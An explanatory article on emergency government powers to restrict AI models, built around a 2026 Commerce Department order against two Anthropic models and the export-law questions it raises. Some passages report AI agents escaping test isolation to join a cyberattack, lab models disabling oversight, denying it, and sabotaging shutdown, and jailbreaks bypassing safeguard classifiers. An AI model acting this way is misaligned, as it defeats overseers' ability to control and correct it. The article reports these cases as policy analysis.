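# Emergency powers to restrict or withdraw AI models after safety incidents, and graduated alternatives

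## Ways to restrict a model and who can do it

An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or commands for other programs. Emergency powers over AI models let a government legally require a company to limit a model, or end access to it, before any court or agency has held a full hearing. These powers were largely theoretical until June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

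The Commerce Department used export control law, which governs the goods and technology that may go to foreign countries and foreign persons. The United States had no law written specifically for restricting AI models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard. A bill since introduced in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It was still in committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's governor released recommendations the same month that would give state officials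 a similar power.

Ways of restricting a model are popularly called "kill switches." Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the phrase makes stopping sound mechanical and all-or-nothing, when most of the difficulty lies in deciding who may stop what, and on what evidence. The mechanical part is also less simple than it sounds, because what an order to take a model offline means depends on where the copies are.

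### Where the model runs

Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and enough suitable chips has a working copy. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that many small, inconspicuous data centres could therefore run a model that only a few large ones could have trained. Stopping the training of new models and stopping the use of existing ones are thus separate tasks. Use matters partly because models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress merely by running, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

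Many frontier models are hosted, meaning that they run on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and users send requests over the internet without receiving the weights. Taking a hosted model offline means that the servers stop answering requests, which is quick, reversible and affects every user at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers countries that depend on American models, stresses that customers are exposed because an administrative order can withdraw a hosted model at any time and without notice. Central control also allows milder steps, such as refusing some requests or some users while the rest of the service continues.

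Hosted models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. For anyone drafting an order, Perez draws a useful distinction between the model, which only emits a request to send an email, and the ordinary program that holds the account's password and sends it. An operator can halt that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Commercial products already work this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The vendor claims that the block holds even against an agent trying to evade it.

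An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can close its own hosted version, and a download platform can delete the files. Neither step removes copies that people have already saved, so open weights are nearly impossible to recall. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the proposal in California's report, says the drafters accept that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

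Closed weights can also end up outside the developer's control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a model for private deployment to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so an order addressed only to the developer would not stop it.

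Companies use some models only internally, for research, testing or writing their own code. Because the public has no access to these models, taking one offline means stopping its training runs and tests, and removing its agents' access to networks and accounts. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. SB 53, the frontier AI law that the California Legislature passed in 2025, partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, seems to leave a gap for internal models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach in July 2026, just before the bill was introduced, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

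### Who controls what

Colgan and colleagues describe escalating responses to a system that has escaped control, from monitoring it to cutting the electricity. For each response, they identify who can act and why it might fail. The table below rearranges this material by party and adds the download platform, which matters only for open weights.

| Party | What it controls | Where its control ends |
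|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights it has kept, its own servers, user accounts, safeguards | Copies on machines that it does not run |
| Deployer (a firm that runs or builds on a model for its own service) | Its agents and their passwords, tools and permissions | Passwords and accounts that an agent has obtained without anyone's knowledge |
| Cloud or data-centre company | The machines and the customer's account | Copies elsewhere |
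| Download platform | The page from which people fetch open weights | Every copy already downloaded |
| Network companies | The connections into and out of a site | Any path that nobody blocked |
| Electricity utility | Grid supply to the site | Backup generators and batteries on the site |

A government owns almost none of these controls, so it acts by ordering one of the parties to use theirs. The order's effect is limited by how much control that party has over the model and how much authority the government has over that party. The power supply is the extreme case. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could currently cut the electricity to an escaped system both lawfully and quickly. If the private firms refused to act, the government's realistic option would be to go to court.

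An AI system may go unstopped because no one has the authority to intervene or because no one has the technical means. Perez analysed 1,213 of some 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring where someone could have intervened but did not, the obstacle was mostly a lack of clear legal authority. For vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means to stop the system were mostly absent. The percentage is a rough guide because two language models classified the incidents and the database holds only what people reported. The split between the two kinds of failure is the more useful finding, since a new statute can quickly grant authority but cannot provide the technical means to stop a system.

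### What sets off an order

The terms "safety incident" and "AI emergency" cover quite different events. For someone deciding what measures to order, the useful distinction is between a fault found before it causes harm, misuse by people, and unauthorized action by the model itself.

The June 2026 order was triggered by a fault. Anthropic had released one of the two models with safeguard classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. These sent questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government cited a demonstrated jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past those safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Such disputes are probably unavoidable when the trigger is a fault, because the case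 for acting rests entirely on a prediction. But a fault is the only trigger that lets a government act before anyone gets hurt.

Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm, and the model may be working much as designed. Emergency planners worry about catastrophic misuse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious actors who obtain from a model the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. The cases before the courts are smaller and unproven. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) mentions more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, brought by people who say its chatbot's conduct led to harm. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. If the misused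 model is hosted, the company can close the user's account, and officials can order it to do so.

Unauthorized action is the trigger behind most of the 2026 proposals. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, some reached the open internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, no official could have known where to send an order.

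The evidence for this trigger can be unreliable. In laboratory experiments that Perez reviews, models disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it afterwards. In one large study, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Perez cautions that the scenarios were artificial, the models often suspected a test, and nobody has real-world base rates. In a set of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was only about 16 per cent. Despite these caveats, an order to stop an agent should rely on controls that the agent cannot change, rather than on telling the model to stop.

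The categories overlap, and parties to a dispute have reason to argue about which one applies. A jailbreak is a fault that becomes a means of misuse when a criminal uses it. The Hugging Face attack looks like a machine acting on its own, but the Attorney General of California rejects the description of rogue systems in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. He calls the attack entirely foreseeable given how the company chose to test models that it knew to be dangerous. On the state's reading, the company's testing should be restricted at least as much as the model.

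### Emergency orders, ordinary enforcement and voluntary pauses

An emergency order is a binding government instruction about a model, and it takes effect before a full hearing. The company complies first and argues afterwards, which makes the order useful but also gives rise to nearly every objection to it.

Ordinary enforcement, by contrast, usually lets a company contest a measure before it takes effect. California's suit, filed on November 16, about four months after the attack, asks a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, to make its development and testing safe, and to pay. OpenAI can contest every allegation before a judgment binds it. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a company spokesman said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. Fines follow a similar timetable. A corrective order, which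 tells a company to fix a fault or a breach by a deadline, is quicker, though the company can usually challenge it before it takes effect. A judge can also grant a temporary injunction within days, but the government must persuade the judge first, which an emergency order does not require.

The AI Kill Switch Act includes both tools. It would set penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations in general and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

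A developer can voluntarily pause its own model. After the July attack, OpenAI said it had restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Developers are well placed to act because they hold the controls, usually see the problem first, and need no legal basis. But they also decide alone when to resume, and they lose money and ground to competitors while they wait. Company promises do little to make up for these weaknesses. The agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed with the White House is nonbinding, as NPR notes, and Perez finds no frontier developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model already in use.

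Some pauses are voluntary only in form. In June 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which Perez describes as complying under protest. No statute compelled it; the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. Such an arrangement can work as fast as an order, but it leaves no document for a court to review and no stated condition for release. The California proposal tries to keep the voluntary stage and back it with compulsion. The developer would have to contain the problem first, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act.

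### What an order has to settle

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who can use them, what they shut off and when they are justified. Perez lists similar questions and adds whose knowledge should count. In practice, an official writing an order has to answer five questions.

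The United States government issued its June order under an export law. Perez finds no American law specific to AI that grants a power to halt a system in operation. Of the forty instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain any binding requirement about stopping a system.

Restricting a model requires deciding how much evidence is enough and whom to believe when the developer and the government disagree about a technical fact. The June directive disclosed no specific national-security finding. California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

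A restriction leaves the model available but limits who may use it, for what purposes or with which tools, while a withdrawal ends all access. The California text calls for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. An order can also have a broader effect than its terms specify. The June order barred foreign nationals, but every American user lost access as well.

An order restricting a model needs an end date or a condition for lifting it. Perez observes that current AI-stop provisions include almost nothing about returning a system to use. California would have officials rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed, but someone would still have to decide when it has.

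Under the California proposal, an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction while the case proceeds. The state's Office of Emergency Services would also have to investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. California has no power to issue such orders today, and the legislature would have to create it.

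## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks that model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguard classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

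Anthropic was already fighting the Trump administration in court. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which keeps its models out of defence contracts. The two sides had also disagreed over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by the Washington Post, recounts that the government approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, which other news accounts named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency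 export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the push for an order began before the jailbreak that prompted it.

### Testing before the release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

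The claim that the government also approved the release rests on unnamed people. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who say that agencies inside the Commerce Department tested Fable 5 and cleared it for launch. A person close to the company told Reuters much the same, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the weaker claim that Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release and the government did not object.

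Approval would have had little legal meaning anyway. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing of frontier models. The Irish Times noted in its first report on the shutdown that the order did not include a power to block a release.

### June 11 and 12

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a major supplier of its computing power. Anthropic has confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. How the report reached the White House is less certain. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the researchers notified Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

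*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source who said Amazon was responding to an administration request for feedback. Axios reported instead that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called. People familiar with Jassy's conversations say he was worried about frontier models in general, not only Anthropic's. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

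Most of what reporters have established about the next day also comes from people who spoke anonymously.

| Time on June 12 (Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet about the model | Unnamed officials, in Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | Officials ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who is on the phone within 75 minutes | A person close to Anthropic, in Cai and Haslett |
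| 1 p.m. | Officials give the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

In the more detailed accounts, the 90-minute deadline came with a telephone demand made before the order, without any legal document. Some reports instead describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order itself. The deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. The binding letter followed almost three hours later and allowed no grace period.

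Officials and the company describe the hours before the letter differently. According to Fortune (2026), senior White House officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. They also said that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A source familiar with Anthropic said the government had given no sign before the warning that it considered Fable a threat. Amodei then joined three calls with a changing group of about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general one. The officials urged him to pull the model voluntarily.

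The administration said Anthropic could also have fixed the flaw, but security experts told the Financial Times that such a repair would take weeks and might not prevent new bypasses. If that estimate is right, Anthropic could meet a 90-minute deadline only by taking the models down.

### The letter

Lutnick himself signed the order, which was an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence before making either model available anywhere abroad or to any foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties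 for violations. He also explained how to apply for a licence, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Regulations under that act let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Whether either ground covers remote access to a running model is contested.

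In his letter, Lutnick named a category of danger, because the regulation requires one, but left out the facts behind it. Two reports that seem to conflict can therefore both be true: Reuters reported that he acted on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

At first the public could not read the order and had to rely on Anthropic's summary. According to the Harvard Law Review, Reuters saw a copy on June 15 and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the order on June 15 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but had to infer which law the department was using.

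### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, gave the administration's version in a post on X on June 13. He presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. It is the most detailed attributed account from the government's side, but it is second-hand.

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks considered the flaw serious because it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he also accused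 Anthropic of inconsistency for keeping its consumer product running after calling itself a safety-first company and lobbying for governments to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

On June 12, Anthropic described the same bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

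The company's second statement, on June 30, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This fits Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), in which people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the worry centred on such "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and repair flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

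Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was far out of line with the findings. She is an outsider, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. A White House official, however, told Cai and Haslett that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof".

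Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly about which comparison matters. If Anthropic's tests are right, this bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But the administration was concerned about the abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. By that reasoning, a hole in Fable's safeguards matters even if a weaker model can do what this bypass did, because the hole might give access to abilities that the weaker model lacks. Anthropic replied that this hole did not give such access. The public evidence supports Anthropic on what Amazon's technique produced, but it cannot show how far a more determined attacker would have got. Critics also doubted the official's premise. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging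 Technology, said the government should expect similar things of OpenAI's and Google's models.

Two other explanations circulated. Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Others suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by presenting the order as proof that his department had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute. Cai and Haslett do not name Hegseth among the officials who took part in the calls, so his comments are weak evidence of the administration's motive.

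### Immediate reactions

On June 14 more than 80 security professionals, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, thought the government should focus on strengthening defences, because criminals ignore export rules.

The order also drew criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, quoted in an Agence France-Presse report in Japan Today, warned that every startup building frontier models was now at the government's mercy. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, accused the order's defenders, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely attacked attempts at regulation under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which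 favours regulation, said that nobody should make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would simply have asked for more testing or safeguards before the release. Some observers put much of the blame on Anthropic, which had warned for years that the most advanced models were dangerous.

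Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a power to block deployments that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated use. On June 12 the company objected that the order followed no statutory process and did not rest on technical facts. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

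On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, who had made the technical evaluations, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would govern withdrawing the order, and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Lieu has since taken up the AI Kill Switch Act.

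### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14 and met Commerce officials the next day. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. But a US official had told the Financial Times that patching this one jailbreak could be enough.

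The government relented in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of government-approved organizations and to the company's own foreign staff. He wrote in a letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

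A second letter, on June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Frenkel and Swanson, who saw it for the New York Times, Lutnick's reason was that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, less than three weeks after the shutdown. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organizations, while Anthropic continued to work with the government on access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

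The main technical change was a new safeguard classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure that does not cover other bypasses. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin against dangerous ones. It says Amazon's technique got past the old classifiers only on a borderline task within that margin. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and users soon complained of restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

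Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested both the original and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it reports this in a single sentence and gives no data. If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose reported weakness had led it to act.

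Anthropic also offered concessions that apply beyond Fable 5. It promised designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need and how easily others could find it. The parties had no such scale on June 12, when one called the flaw minor and the other compared it to a weapon.

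It is unclear how much of this the government required. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter refers to commitments by Anthropic whose terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep those commitments, but outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, defended the order on July 14 at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review took place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter.

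Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's warning. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

His answer does not explain when the government concluded that the risk was unacceptable. Days before the order, agencies in the same department had reportedly cleared Fable 5. Amazon's findings reached the White House on Thursday, and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. In the reported testimony, Kessler identified no CAISI assessment from the hours in between. The only check officials have described to reporters is the NSA's.

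Several members objected to governing by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said rules should be transparent and apply equally. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation meant more national security, though he expected the government to develop further rules on frontier releases. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing such models.

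Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. His reply supports what one person told Axios the day after the shutdown, that the order amounted to a de facto licensing regime.

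Relations had improved by September. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when Lutnick was asked on September 2 whether he trusted Amodei, he said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had done what the administration asked.

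## Does export control law cover access to a running model?

Lutnick's letter required a licence before a foreigner could query a model running on Anthropic's servers. Export law had never clearly applied to such use. Lawyers disagree more about whether sending a model questions and receiving answers involves exporting AI technology than about whether the Commerce Department may control that technology.

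### How an export control works

An export control requires a person to get a government licence before sending certain items to certain places or recipients. In the United States, ECRA provides the authority and the EAR contain the detailed rules. BIS's *Part 734* gives the bureau jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere, with some listed exceptions. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An item under the bureau's jurisdiction needs a licence only if another rule requires one because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it.

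Most exports are shipments or transmissions out of the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Showing controlled technology to a Brazilian student in Ohio therefore counts as exporting it to Brazil, unless the student has a green card. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and people whom the law classes as "protected individuals".

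The Commerce Department usually imposes a new licence requirement by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sent such letters to American semiconductor companies, requiring licences for dealings with particular Chinese parties that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The letters were private and often preceded broader public restrictions. They covered physical products and specific buyers in one country, whereas the letter to Anthropic used the same procedure for a hosted service and every foreign national.

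### The military-intelligence provision

Lutnick relied partly on 15 C.F.R. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item within the bureau's jurisdiction. BIS may do this if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use in certain countries, or to one of those countries' military-intelligence agencies. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further groups. The section also names agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS introduced controls of this kind because ECRA directs the President to control, among other things, Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services.

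Commerce's best argument for a worldwide order is that a licence requirement limited to Russia could be evaded. The provision covers the listed agencies wherever their people are, and a Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from Paris under a French name. The company might not be able to tell him from a real French customer. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some basis in the public record.

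But the same argument would justify requiring a licence worldwide for almost any useful software sold online, which would make the list of countries pointless. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation defines such a use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain listed military items in support of an intelligence agency, so breaking into a foreign ministry's email does not obviously qualify.

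Commerce would have a stronger argument if it relied on the likely user, because that part of the provision does not depend on listed military items. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5. If the report is true and the group had ties to military intelligence, that access would be relevant to Mythos 5 but would have little bearing on Fable 5.

Applying for a licence was also a limited remedy, because under § 744.22 BIS starts from a presumption that it will deny the application.

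### The emerging-technology provision

Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging technology. It has no list of countries and expressly allows an is-informed letter. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

These controls apply only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and identifying it takes time. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must work with other agencies to decide which technologies are essential to national security. They have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American development of it, and whether the control would work. They also have to allow public notice and comment. BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because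 the sorting sometimes delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

The wording of § 4817 suggests that even an interim control must apply to technology the agencies have already identified, since "interim" describes the control. Commerce could argue instead that interim controls exist for the period before this process finishes. Kessler may have been right that is-informed letters generally need no interagency review, but a letter that relies on § 4817 needs an earlier identification, and the reports of his testimony mention none. Representative Liccardo's office published a June 18 letter in which the four House members asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

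Section 4817 gives the secretary more latitude over which countries a control covers. Congress required at least a licence for exports to countries under embargo and set no maximum. However, the secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, which is hard to reconcile with applying the same rule to Britain and North Korea.

Section 4817 also creates a less noticed problem for Commerce, because it forbids controls on anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b). That section protects "informational materials", a category meant to keep information moving freely across borders. Section 4817 brings in this protection by cross-reference, although the EAR generally lack it and Harvard Law Review treats it as a feature of sanctions law that the EAR do not share. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, filed on June 23, a Fable 5 customer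 with employees in Canada argues, among other things, that the model and its answers are informational materials. Lutnick made that argument easier to raise by citing § 4817.

### Controlling the weights

Both provisions require an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country, so Commerce has to identify what left the company. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself.

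The government has tried to control model weights before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights to most destinations.

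The rule therefore gives Commerce a precedent for treating weights as a controlled item, but not for treating access that way. Mayer Brown notes that it did not address whether a model, as distinct from its weights, is technology at all. The rule was also not in use by June 2026, as Commerce had set aside its only existing category for weights a year before it wanted one. In May 2025 BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describe a decision not to enforce it.

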